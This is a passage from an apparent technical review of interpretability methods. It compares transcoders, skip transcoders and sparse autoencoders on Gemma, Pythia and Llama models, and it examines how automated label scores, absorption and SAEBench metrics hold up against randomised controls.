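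*DifFRACT*'s transcoders matched or slightly beat SAEs on reconstruction, but in its pruned graphs for image latents, other latents carried only 46% of the effect on the target. Error nodes carried 30%, which includes paths the search had cut short as well as reconstruction error. In the graphs for text latents, other latents carried 84%. In language models, replacement and completeness scores measure how much influence passes through latents rather than error nodes, and they are more relevant to tracing than the single-layer loss.

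A transcoder can be useful even when it explains only part of what an MLP does. Dunefsky and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. They replaced one important MLP with a transcoder and kept only the latents that varied most across such prompts. With fewer than 24 latents, the model did better on the task than with the same number of the MLP's own neurons. Adding the 24th latent made performance drop sharply, because it raised the scores of all years about equally, and even the full transcoder did worse than the original MLP. The transcoder therefore gave a shorter description of most of the behaviour than the neurons did. Because the comparison was with neurons, it doesn't show whether SAE latents would have done as well.

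Tracing has also brought only a modest practical gain over a simpler way of choosing latents. *DifFRACT* tried to make the image generator draw objects in unusual colours, such as a white stop sign, by suppressing a latent for red together with three others. The requested colour appeared in 82.1% of images when the three came from the attribution graph, and in 76.7% when they were the latents that most often fired together with the red one, a rule that could also be applied to SAE latents. The difference was not statistically significant. Using the graph destroyed the object less often, in 13.8% of images rather than 21.7%. All the latents came from the same transcoders, so the experiment tests the graph and not the dictionary. It doesn't compare the graph with a gradient-based circuit, which can be built with SAEs.

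In another test on the same generator, the graph pointed to latents that a ranking by activation would have missed. For a prompt about a baseball bat, these latents fire on related words such as "glove" and "batter" but not on the bat itself. Suppressing them removed the object's identity but kept its shape in 87.5% of images, compared with 27.1% for latents that fire on the bat.

For Gemma 2 2B, the choice between an SAE and a transcoder depends on the claim. An SAE suits someone who only wants to know what an MLP's output contains, because they have no connections to trace and, in the published comparison, the SAE gives better reconstruction for the same number of active latents. Claiming that one latent drives another across many kinds of text requires the transcoder's fixed connections. Anyone making that claim should also report how much of the effect runs through error nodes and test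 the connection in the original model on texts other than the one that suggested it.

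## Automated labels for transcoder and autoencoder latents

Dunefsky and colleagues had a person rate 50 latents from each dictionary, which was too small a sample to show a difference between transcoders and SAEs. Later comparisons have a language model write a description of each latent and then test that description on other text. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Gonçalo Paulo, Stepan Shabalin and Nora Belrose used this method on about 500 latents per dictionary. They found transcoder latents easier to describe than the latents of SAEs trained on MLP outputs, and advised researchers to switch. However, their plain transcoders also disturbed the model's predictions more than the SAEs did. The case for switching to plain transcoders therefore depends on which measure matters more, but a modified transcoder did better than the SAEs on both.

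### How a language model writes and tests a label

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They run the model on about 10 million tokens and record where each latent fires. For each latent, an *explainer* model reads 40 snippets, each 32 tokens long, in which the latent fired. The tokens where it fired are marked, with the activation strengths listed, and the explainer writes a short description of the pattern. A *scorer* model then uses only this description to predict the latent's behaviour on other snippets. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose used Llama 3.1 70B in both roles.

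The choice of snippets affects the description. In an SAE for Gemma 2 9B, one latent fires most strongly on text about buffers. Given only the snippets where it fired most strongly, the explainer described the latent as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. This description scored 80% on fuzzing, one of the tests explained below. Given snippets from the latent's whole range, the explainer described it as words for separation or words such as "buff" and "Buffy", which scored 95%. The broader description predicts the latent better, but it combines unrelated things. A high score therefore shows that a description can be used to predict a latent, but the latent may still not stand for one concept. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose drew snippets evenly from ten levels of firing strength, so their descriptions had to cover weak activations too.

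*Detection* asks the scorer which snippets activate the latent. Suppose the description is "words for returning to an earlier place or state", and the scorer answers 1 for a snippet that it expects to activate the latent and 0 for one that it does not:

| Snippet | Does the latent fire? | Scorer's answer | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "they turned back before dark" | Yes | 1 | Yes |
| "profits sank to their 2010 level" | Yes | 0 | No |
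| "a recipe for lentil soup" | No | 0 | Yes |
| "please return the form by Friday" | No | 1 | No |
| "the committee met on Tuesday" | No | 0 | Yes |

Using the description, the scorer judges three of the five snippets correctly, a detection score of 60%. The miss in the second row suggests that the description is too narrow, and the false alarm in the fourth suggests that it is also too broad. In the real test, the scorer judged 50 snippets that activate the latent and 50 that do not, so guessing would score about 50%.

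In *fuzzing*, the scorer sees snippets with some tokens marked and decides whether those tokens fit the description. In the first snippet above, it should accept a mark on "back" and reject one on "dark". In *simulation*, the scorer predicts how strongly the latent fires on every token. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual strengths, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. Simulation takes a lot of compute, so Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose ran it on only 50 latents per dictionary. They also used only snippets that activate the latent, so it does not test whether the description wrongly fits other text.

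These tests can give very different scores for the same latent. In one example from Paulo and colleagues, a latent labelled roughly "verbs that link a subject to additional information" scored 90% on fuzzing but 43% on detection. The scorer could recognise a marked "is" as such a verb, but the label was too vague about context for it to predict which texts would activate the latent. Another latent, labelled as web addresses with query parameters, scored 97% on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation, because the scorer did not know which part of the address mattered. Human ratings of 81 labels correlated best with fuzzing scores (rank correlation 0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59).

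The equal mix of active and silent snippets also makes labels look more precise than they are on ordinary text, where most latents fire on fewer than one token in a thousand. Suppose a latent fires in one snippet in 1,000, and its description fits 90% of the active snippets and 5% of the silent ones. Its detection score is 92.5%. But in 100,000 ordinary snippets, the description would fit 90 active ones and 4,995 silent ones, so the latent would fire in fewer than 2% of the snippets its description fits. The scores can still be used to compare dictionaries, since the same test applies to both, but a score of 85% does not mean that a label is right 85% of the time.

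### The skip transcoder

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose compared SAEs with plain transcoders and with their own *skip transcoder*, which adds a linear path from the MLP's input straight to the output:

$$f(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_1x+b_1) + W_{skip}\,x + b_2$$

The first term is an ordinary transcoder with TopK latents. Training starts with $W_2$ and $W_{skip}$ at zero and $b_2$ at the average MLP output, so the skip transcoder initially outputs that average for every token. The latents and the linear path then train together.

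The linear path helps because, with 32 active latents, small changes to a sparse transcoder's input can change its output along at most 32 directions. Suppose part of an MLP's work is to halve every number in its input. Pythia-160M has vectors of 768 numbers, so a plain transcoder could only approximate this, and would have to use latents to do so. A skip transcoder can do it exactly by putting one half on the diagonal of $W_{skip}$, which leaves its latents for the nonlinear part.

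A skip transcoder's label scores describe its latents alone, however, whereas its loss increase also reflects the linear path.

### Better labels and worse predictions

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose trained all their dictionaries to reconstruct MLP outputs, using TopK activations and 8 billion tokens of text. They tested plain transcoders only on Pythia-160M. The dictionaries had 32,768 latents for Pythia-160M, 65,536 for Pythia-410M and 131,072 for the two larger models. The last column gives the loss increase as a percentage of the original loss, and a dash marks a missing result.

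| Model | Active per token | Dictionary | Fuzzing (%) | Detection (%) | Simulation | Loss increase (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32 | SAE | 74.6 | 70.2 | 0.28 | 1.10 |
| Pythia-160M | 32 | Plain transcoder | 85.4 | 78.7 | 0.46 | 1.23 |
| Pythia-160M | 32 | Skip transcoder | 86.4 | 80.9 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | SAE | 71.8 | 67.2 | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | Plain transcoder | 83.7 | 77.5 | – | 1.46 |
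| Pythia-160M | 64 | Skip transcoder | 86.9 | 81.1 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| Pythia-410M | 32 | SAE | 78.4 | 72.7 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Pythia-410M | 32 | Skip transcoder | 89.5 | 83.8 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | SAE | 77.2 | 71.7 | 0.34 | 1.50 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | Skip transcoder | 85.7 | 79.4 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | SAE | 80.5 | 75.8 | 0.35 | 1.60 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | Skip transcoder | 84.6 | 79.6 | 0.44 | 0.53 |

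The skip transcoder scores 4 to 15 points higher than the SAE on fuzzing, a gap too large to be explained by which latents were sampled. In one SAE that Paulo and colleagues scored in 2024, the middle half of the latents had fuzzing scores between 67% and 86%. If the spread is similar here, the difference between two averages of 500 latents each would have a standard error of about one percentage point. The skip transcoder's one-point lead over the plain transcoder with 32 active latents could therefore be chance.

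On Pythia-160M, the plain transcoder scores higher than the SAE on fuzzing but raises the model's loss more, so their ranking depends on the metric. With 32 active latents, the transcoder leads by 10.8 points on fuzzing and raises the loss by 1.23%, compared with 1.10% for the SAE. With 64, it leads by 11.9 points and raises the loss by 1.46%, compared with 0.79%. If the model's original loss were 3.0, the differences in loss between the two would be about 0.004 and 0.020. These are small in absolute terms, but with 64 active latents the transcoder raises the loss by nearly twice as much as the SAE.

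Such a reversal is possible because the scores test different parts of a dictionary. A label score depends only on where a latent fires, which its encoder determines, while loss increase depends on the combined output of all the latents. A latent that fires on unrelated contexts would lower the average label score, but it can still improve the loss by adding useful detail to the output.

The wider gap with 64 active latents is weaker evidence than it looks. Going from 32 to 64 improved the SAE and the skip transcoder but made the plain transcoder worse, even though a transcoder with more active latents per token should be able to reconstruct at least as well. This suggests a training problem or noise rather than a limit of the design. The smaller gap with 32 active latents is more consistent. In layer-by-layer results for Pythia-160M, the plain transcoder increased loss more than the SAE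 did in five of six layers and tied in the other.

Gated MLPs may be one reason transcoders were less accurate than SAEs in Gemma Scope. But Pythia's MLPs are not gated, so gating cannot be the only reason plain transcoders fall behind. They also do not always fall behind, as the results of *DifFRACT* and *Sparse Transformer* show.

The skip transcoder resolves the conflict in the table because it has better label scores and a smaller loss increase than the SAE in all five settings. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) uses skip transcoders for this reason. But the table does not show how much of the improvement in loss comes from the linear path alone. If a linear map with no latents could reproduce much of the MLP, a skip transcoder could have a low loss increase even if its well-labelled latents explained only the remainder. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose leave a comparison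 with such a linear map to later work.

The value of a linear path may also depend on what it is added to. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that, in Gemma 3 4B, adding a linear path to a replacement built from the MLP's own neurons reduced FVU but did not bring the model's output probabilities closer to the original.

### Sparse probing, absorption and the tests they could not run

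Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose also ran two tests from SAEBench, a collection of benchmarks for SAEs. One of these, *sparse probing*, measures whether a few latents are enough to classify text by a property such as its sentiment or language. The researchers describe SAEs and skip transcoders as similar on this test, with skip transcoders slightly ahead in later layers. Their layer-by-layer results support the similarity better than the later-layer advantage. Among the 16 layers with results for both methods, the skip transcoder was ahead in nine. The SAE was ahead in the other seven, including all three from Gemma 2 2B.

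Absorption scores did not separate the methods either. Absorption occurs, for example, when a latent for words beginning with L fails to activate on "lion" because a latent for that word activates instead. The scores, where lower is better, varied widely between layers. In the first layer of Llama 3.2 1B, the SAE scored 80.7 and the skip transcoder 4.7. In layer 14, the SAE scored 0.1 and the skip transcoder 52.0. Across all three models, the SAE had the lower score in 11 of 18 layers, but the error ranges were often around 20 points. Training on the MLP's input-output function instead of its output doesn't remove the incentive for a specific latent to replace a general one, so there was little reason to expect a transcoder to fix the problem.

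They could not adapt SAEBench's tests of unlearning and concept erasure, which involve removing knowledge or a concept from the model by editing latents. These tests need latents that contain all the information in the residual stream at a given token, but a transcoder's latents contain only what one MLP adds. If the stream already indicates before layer 10 that a text is about medicine, deleting every medical latent from a layer 10 transcoder would leave that information in place. An SAE on MLP outputs has the same limitation, so the missing tests matter mainly when choosing between a transcoder and an SAE on the residual stream.

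### Later checks of the label advantage

*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) is the closest independent check, and it found almost no difference in label scores between autoencoder and transcoder latents. It compared ready-made Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B. The autoencoder and transcoder both reconstruct the MLP's output, and the transcoder has no skip connection.

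| Measure | SAE | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Label score | 0.782 | 0.790 |
| Variance explained | 0.699 | 0.637 |
| Sparse probing | 0.846 | 0.854 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.087 | 0.025 |
| Latents a person could interpret | 15 of 50 | 27 of 50 |
| Of these, latents for a concept rather than a surface pattern | 9 | 11 |

The transcoder again reconstructs less accurately, but its lead in label score has shrunk to less than one point. One likely reason is that the Gemma Scope SAE is better, explaining about 70% of the variance. The Gemma SAEs that Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose trained explained only 17 to 22% in the four layers they tested, whereas their skip transcoders explained 67 to 82%. These dictionaries differ in the number of latents and in how they enforce sparsity, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the skip transcoders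 were compared with weak SAEs on Gemma.

In the human rating, one of the researchers judged the latents without knowing where each came from. The transcoder's lead of 12 interpretable latents in 50 is about two and a half standard errors. Most of that lead comes from latents that respond to surface patterns, such as a particular word or punctuation mark. The transcoder had 16 of these and the SAE had six. The transcoder's lead of two in conceptual latents could easily be due to chance. In the 2024 rating by Dunefsky and colleagues, the SAE had more latents tied to particular tokens than the transcoder did, although that SAE reconstructed the MLP's input. Neither rating shows that transcoders find more concepts.

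Label scores also depend heavily on how researchers compute them. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored SAE latents in Pythia-160M and the 8-billion-parameter model Apertus while varying the source of the text, the random draw of snippets, the explainer model and the wording of the description. Together, these factors accounted for more of the variation in scores than the choice among three SAE designs, for every metric and both models. Detection scores for individual latents stayed largely stable when descriptions were reworded, with a reliability of 0.82 on Pythia and 0.93 on Apertus, where 1 means that differences between latents account for all the variation. Fuzzing was the least reliable metric, at 0.24 and 0.27.

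This is a strong reason not to compare label scores from different papers. It matters less for comparisons like that of Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, who used one procedure for every dictionary on a given model. Averages over many latents are also steadier than individual scores. van der Ben and colleagues found that average detection on Pythia-160M ranged only from 0.655 to 0.688 across four sources of text. The transcoders' detection leads of 8 to 14 points on the Pythia models are much larger than that range, but their lead of 3.8 points on Gemma 2 2B is not. This is only a rough guide, because van der Ben and colleagues calculate detection somewhat differently. Transcoders also score higher on detection and simulation, so the overall result does not depend on fuzzing. But van der Ben and colleagues did not test transcoders, so a change of procedure might still affect transcoder latents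 and SAE latents differently.

A researcher could also skip the dictionary and label the MLP's own neurons. Ye and colleagues kept only the ten most active neurons on each token and obtained a label score of 0.772, just below the scores for both dictionaries. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that sparsified neurons matched or beat all eight tested transcoders on sparse probing, so for broad properties such as sentiment, a transcoder may add little to the neurons it replaces. Transcoders were clearly better at finding very specific features. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder latent had the phrase in its strongest example 75.6% of the time, while the best-matching neuron almost never did.

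### Whether to stop training SAEs

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose recommend transcoders, preferably with a skip connection, over SAEs on MLP outputs. This is reasonable advice for someone training a new dictionary to find features within an MLP. Transcoder latents had average label scores at least as high as those of SAE latents in every comparison here, and the skip connection removed the extra loss on all four models they tested. Someone using the existing Gemma Scope dictionaries has less reason to switch, because those SAEs reconstruct better than the transcoders and the labels are about equally good.

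Transcoders may get better labels partly because of where their encoders read, rather than what they reconstruct. A transcoder's encoder reads the MLP's input, which contains information from the whole residual stream, while an SAE on the MLP's output reads only what that MLP adds. When Dunefsky and colleagues had both encoders read the MLP's input, the difference in the number of interpretable latents was small enough to be due to chance. Paulo and colleagues had also found slightly better labels for SAEs on the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B than for SAEs on its MLP outputs, with median detection scores of 83% and 79% and fuzzing scores of 81% and 79%. These differences are smaller than most of the gaps between SAEs and transcoders, so where the encoder reads probably doesn't explain the whole advantage. Comparing labels for an SAE trained on the MLP's input with those for the other dictionaries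 would show how much it explains.

This explanation suggests that SAEs on the residual stream may already have much of the transcoder's advantage, because their encoders also read the stream. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose did not train any of these SAEs, but they suggest that anyone planning several dictionaries for one model should consider transcoders instead, because SAEs on neighbouring layers of the residual stream learn very similar features, while those on neighbouring MLPs learn different ones. This is a good argument for someone who wants to cover a whole model, but it is weaker for someone who needs only one dictionary to study what the model represents at one point in its computation.

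They also point out that a skip transcoder can reconstruct the residual stream if the researcher adds the identity matrix to $W_{skip}$, which passes the existing stream through unchanged. Researchers could then learn little about the latents from reconstruction scores. In the earlier example, where the stream had a variance of 100 and the squared errors were 1 for the transcoder and 2 for the SAE, the converted transcoder would have an FVU of 0.01 and the SAE 0.02. Yet the transcoder's latents would describe at most the small part that one MLP added, and the rest of the stream would pass through without a label.

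A concept that attention adds to the residual stream would appear among the transcoder's latents only if that MLP responds to it. A residual-stream SAE could represent the concept even if the MLP did not respond to it, so the SAE is the more natural choice for finding what information is present at a layer. Testing whether its labels are also as good as a skip transcoder's would require scoring both at the same layer with the same procedure.

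## Whether a good label score shows that a feature was found

A high label score means that a description predicts where a latent fires. Feature discovery needs the stronger claim that the latent stands for a property the network represents. Shi and colleagues point out that a network may not use a feature that people can describe well. To test how far label scores support the stronger claim, one group fixed parts of the dictionary at random values, and another trained ordinary dictionaries on networks with random weights. Scores often stayed high in both experiments.

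### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary SAEs, trained on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, with three restricted versions. The *frozen decoder* version keeps the decoder directions at their random starting values and trains only the encoder. The *frozen encoder* version keeps the encoder directions random and trains only the firing thresholds and the decoder. The *soft-frozen decoder* version lets each decoder direction move but keeps its cosine similarity to its random start at 0.8 or above.

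The table gives averages over three training runs for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Each has 73,728 latents, of which 160 fire on an average token. The last column comes from RAVEL, a test that copies selected latents from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit changes the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan but leaves its answer for the language spoken there as French.

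| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing, one latent | Sparse probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues also scored labels for 200 latents from each SAE, using a detection test where guessing scores 0.50. The trained SAE averaged 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88, with one run each.

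The paper's conclusion that the controls match trained SAEs is fair for the soft-frozen version's label and editing scores, but it overstates the other results. The frozen decoder comes closest of the controls on probing but does much worse on editing. Across all the models, layers and SAE designs tested with three runs, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-latent probing, 20 of 30 on editing and all 30 on variance explained.

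The soft-frozen decoder can also learn more than "near random" suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start $r$ can equal $0.8r + 0.6f$, where $f$ is any direction at right angles to $r$. Its cosine with $f$ is 0.6, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The latent could therefore have learned a good part of a real feature. Korznikov and colleagues partly answer this objection by tightening the limit to 0.95, which allows a cosine with $f$ of at most 0.31. The editing score fell only to 0.681 under this tighter limit.

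Freezing the decoder restricts what a latent writes, but a label score depends only on the encoder, which trained freely in both decoder controls. The score of 0.88 therefore shows that a good label is poor evidence that a latent's decoder direction is a feature of the network. It doesn't show that arbitrary firing patterns get good labels. The frozen encoder tests this directly, and its labels were much worse, with only about 30% of latents scoring above 0.7.

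If the sample was representative, 30% of this dictionary would be more than 20,000 latents that have a fairly accurate label despite their random encoder directions. A researcher could pick many striking examples from them, so a selection of well-labelled latents is weak evidence that training found anything.

### Labels for networks with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the network rather than the SAE. They trained SAEs on the residual stream of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several random versions of each model. One version was the model before any training. In another, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained matrix. As a negative control, they fed the trained model fresh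 random noise in place of each token's vector, so the same token had a different vector each time it appeared.

Each SAE had 100 latents scored on fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control was near chance. In the smallest models, the trained versions had a clearer lead over the random ones.

An SAE trained on a random network can have well-labelled latents because the network preserves much of the structure in its input. Suppose an input vector is a sparse sum of directions, $x = Dz$, where $z$ is a list with few nonzero entries. A layer that multiplies $x$ by a random matrix $W$ outputs $Wx = (WD)z$. The layer changes the directions but not $z$, so an SAE may still be able to recover $z$. If one entry of $z$ stands for the word "river", a latent that fires on "river" will get an accurate label even though the network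 has learned nothing about rivers. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy models that random nonlinear layers make their inputs sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more.

This control shows that a high average label score does not establish that the network learned the features, even though the labels may be correct. Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may capture more from trained networks than from random ones, and they found one measure that reflects such a difference. For each latent, they used entropy to measure how widely its activation spreads over different tokens. A latent that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if latents there respond to more abstract properties. In the random models it stayed lower, because many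 latents responded to only one or a few tokens.

Entropy cannot replace the label score, because the noise control had high entropy throughout. But if a latent fires on many different tokens and still has an accurate label, it is harder to explain as something merely carried over from the input.

### The other tests in SAEBench

Good labels for random networks are a reason to test latents in ways that do not start from a description. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, ran eight metrics on more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, trained on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. The suite includes label scores, reconstruction, RAVEL and absorption. Its sparse probing test covers 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising a profession, a language or the sentiment of a review, and uses the latents whose average activation differs most between texts with and without the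 property. The other three tests delete or suppress latents:

- **Spurious correlation removal** starts with a classifier that has learned to confuse two properties, such as profession and gender. Deleting a few latents for gender should make it better at recognising the profession.
- **Targeted probe perturbation** deletes the latents most relevant to one class and checks that only the classifier for that class gets worse.
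- **Unlearning** forces latents that fire on biology texts to negative values. The model should then fail questions about dangerous biology but still answer questions on other subjects.

As a baseline for these tests, Karvonen and colleagues probed the residual stream's channels directly at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and got an accuracy of 0.65. The soft-frozen SAE's one-latent score of 0.659 is barely higher, so despite its success at labelling, it had little success at isolating these particular properties.

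Better reconstruction at a given sparsity did not reliably come with better scores on other metrics. Gated SAEs, for example, recovered more of the model's loss than SAEs trained with p-annealing, but had more absorption. ReLU SAEs reconstructed worst, yet the largest ones did best on one-latent probing when more than 200 latents were active per token.

Label scores conflicted most clearly with some other metrics when Karvonen and colleagues enlarged the dictionaries from about 4,000 latents to 65,000. Label scores and reconstruction generally improved in every design, but absorption became clearly worse in all but one, and spurious correlation removal became clearly worse in most. A researcher who chose a dictionary size by label score would therefore usually have chosen the one with the most absorption.

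### How absorption happens

Suppose an SAE has one latent for words that start with S and another for the word "snake". Both should fire on "snake". But the sparsity penalty increases with each active latent, and training can reduce it by adding the "starts with S" direction to the snake latent's output. The SAE can then reconstruct "snake" just as well without the general latent, which now stands for "starts with S, except snake".

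Absorption differs from *feature splitting*, in which several specific latents replace a general one. If a punctuation latent splits into latents for commas, full stops and question marks, a researcher can see that the general latent is gone. After absorption, the general latent remains and looks intact, and its strongest examples don't show the cases where it fails to fire.

SAEBench measures absorption with first letters because the correct answer is always known. Karvonen and colleagues train a classifier on the residual stream for each letter, which gives a direction $p$ for "starts with S". They then find the main latent or latents for that letter. For a given word, let $M$ be the amount that the main latents write along $p$, and $A$ the amount that other latents write along it:

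$$M = \sum_{i \in \text{main}} z_i\,(d_i \cdot p), \qquad A = \sum_{i \in \text{others}} z_i\,(d_i \cdot p), \qquad \text{absorption} = \frac{A}{A+M}$$

Only latents that write a positive amount along $p$ count towards $A$. The score is zero if the main latents already account for everything the residual stream contains along $p$. Suppose the stream has a value of 8 along $p$ for each of these words:

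| Word | Main latent for S ($M$) | Other latents ($A$) | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| sun | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| silver | 2 | 6 | 0.75 |
| snake | 0 | 6 | 1 |

The SAE's score, here 0.58, is the average over all words whose first letter the classifier gets right. Under the default settings, any latent that writes even slightly along $p$ counts as absorbing, so a score a little above zero doesn't prove that the main latent fails to fire on words where it should. Large differences between SAEs are more informative.

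The absorption test covers only spelling, but the same incentive exists wherever one property implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal". The incentive grows with dictionary size because a larger dictionary has room for more specific latents. *A is for Absorption* (2024), which introduced the test, found more absorption in Gemma Scope SAEs that were wider or had fewer active latents.

### Matryoshka SAEs reverse the ranking

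Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the training objective to remove this incentive. They order the latents and require the first few to reconstruct the activation without help from the rest. A larger group that includes the first must then do the same, and so on up to the whole dictionary. If $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of group sizes, the main part of the loss is

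$$\sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \Big\lVert x - \Big(b_{dec} + \sum_{i \le m} z_i\, d_i\Big) \Big\rVert^2$$

Suppose latent 50 fires on female words and latent 10,000 on the name "Lily", and one group contains the first 2,000 latents. If latent 50 stopped firing on "Lily", the full dictionary could still reconstruct the activation by using latent 10,000. But the group lacks that latent, so its reconstruction error would rise. Training to reduce that error therefore favors keeping latent 50 active on "Lily".

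In an ordinary SAE with 300 latents, trained on a small language model of children's stories, one latent fired on "she", "girl" and names including "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily" because a separate latent fired on that name instead. On artificial data with known parent and child features, the Matryoshka SAE's parent latents stayed active alongside their child latents, while an ordinary SAE's parent latents stopped firing.

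The Matryoshka objective makes reconstruction somewhat less accurate, because early latents must serve the small groups as well as the full dictionary. With 40 active latents per token on Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs left slightly more variance unexplained than ordinary SAEs but had much less absorption. Karvonen and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger comparison. Matryoshka SAEs ranked fifth of seven designs on reconstruction with fewer than 100 active latents, but they were best on five of the eight metrics, including absorption, sparse probing and RAVEL, with between 40 and 200. Their absorption also worsened only slightly as the dictionary grew. The two papers share authors, so they are not fully independent.

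*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), an audit by a SAEBench co-author, weakens part of this result. It found that two of the five metrics on which Matryoshka SAEs led, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, fail basic checks. In some settings, both scores fell as an SAE trained. On artificial data with known features, spurious correlation removal also scored a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. The audit did not cover absorption, because that metric is meant to diagnose one failure, not to measure overall quality.

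The evidence for Matryoshka SAEs comes mainly from absorption, sparse probing and RAVEL, and the case for them assumes that the network has general features with specific ones beneath them. Korznikov and colleagues tested several designs on artificial data with 3,200 independent features, which have no such hierarchy. When some features were far more common than others, the Matryoshka SAE explained 71% of the variance but recovered fewer than 10% of the features. Lower absorption is still worth a small loss in reconstruction when looking for general concepts in a language model, because a latent with unknown exceptions is an unreliable indicator of a general concept.

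### What "monosemantic" demands

Researchers call a latent *monosemantic* if it responds to a single concept. A label score tests part of this, mostly *precision*, the share of a latent's firings that fit the label. It measures *sensitivity*, the share of cases fitting the label on which the latent fires, much less well. Suppose a latent fires on every female name except "Lily", and "Lily" appears in one of every 1,000 snippets on which the latent does not fire. A test that uses 50 of those snippets would include no "Lily" about 95% of the time, so the label "female names" could get a perfect score. To find the gap, a researcher has to collect text that fits the label and check whether the latent fires on it.

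In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used artificial activations with known features and found a trade-off between precision and sensitivity that depends on L0. A dictionary may therefore have more precise latents only because they miss more cases.

A label can also score well because a test undersamples weak activations. SAEBench's label test uses 14 sequences for each latent: the two on which it fires most strongly, two from a draw weighted by activation strength, and ten chosen at random. Suppose a latent fires 10 times at strength 10 on legal text and 90 times at strength 0.5 on unrelated text. In the weighted draw, legal text would have a total weight of 100 and the rest 45, so 69% of draws would be legal text, although it accounts for only a tenth of the firings. The label "legal text" would look much more accurate than it is. The mix of sequences also makes scores look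 high, since a scorer that always answered "no" would usually get ten of 14 right, or 71%. Weak activations matter less to someone who counts a latent as present only above a high threshold, but the threshold should then be part of the claim.

A latent can pass all these checks and still combine two features. If red things and triangles often occur together, an SAE can use one fewer active latent by learning a single latent for red triangles. The label "red triangle" might be both precise and sensitive, even if the network represents colour and shape separately. An intervention would reveal more than the label score. If the network does represent them separately, a researcher should be able to change its answer about the colour without affecting its answer about the shape, and a single combined latent would not allow that.

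A further check is to retrain the dictionary and see whether the same latent appears. Chanin cites a finding by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose that only about 30% of features are shared between SAEs trained from different random seeds. Matryoshka training reduces absorption, but *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that it does not guarantee the same features from one run to the next. A latent that does not recur may still have an accurate label, for example if one run learns a single latent for punctuation and another learns separate latents for commas and full stops.

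### What label scores are still good for

Label scores still have some value despite the results of these controls. A low score is good evidence against a proposed description. The scores also detect when a latent has no consistent meaning, because they dropped sharply when Heap and colleagues fed the network noise and when Korznikov and colleagues randomised the encoder. They are repeatable as well. When Chanin scored the same Gemma Scope SAE five times, the average was 0.839 and the standard deviation was 0.004. However, the scores could not reliably distinguish four similar Matryoshka SAEs once he accounted for differences between training runs.

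The main advantage of label scores over the other tests is that they can apply to any latent that fires often enough to provide examples. Absorption and sparse probing need concepts with known answers, and Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that such concepts involve only a small fraction of an SAE's latents. Someone who wants a detector for a property of text can reasonably start with label scores and then test sensitivity, since it may not matter whether the network learned the property or inherited it from its input. To claim that the network learned it, they should also report the same scores for a randomised version of the network.

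Most of this evidence comes from SAEs alone. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, as well as Ye and colleagues, ran sparse probing and absorption tests on transcoders, but the frozen controls, the random networks, SAEBench's comparison of designs and Chanin's audit all used SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues say their controls would also work for transcoders and crosscoders, but they did not run them on either and do not claim that the results would carry over.

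A useful test for transcoders would be to randomise only the MLP and keep the rest of the trained network. If the latents still got good labels, the transcoder's advantage in label scores would reflect the MLP's input more than its computation. For crosscoders, even a perfect label cannot show which model has the feature, because the models share each latent's activation.

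## Attribution graphs from cross-layer and per-layer dictionaries

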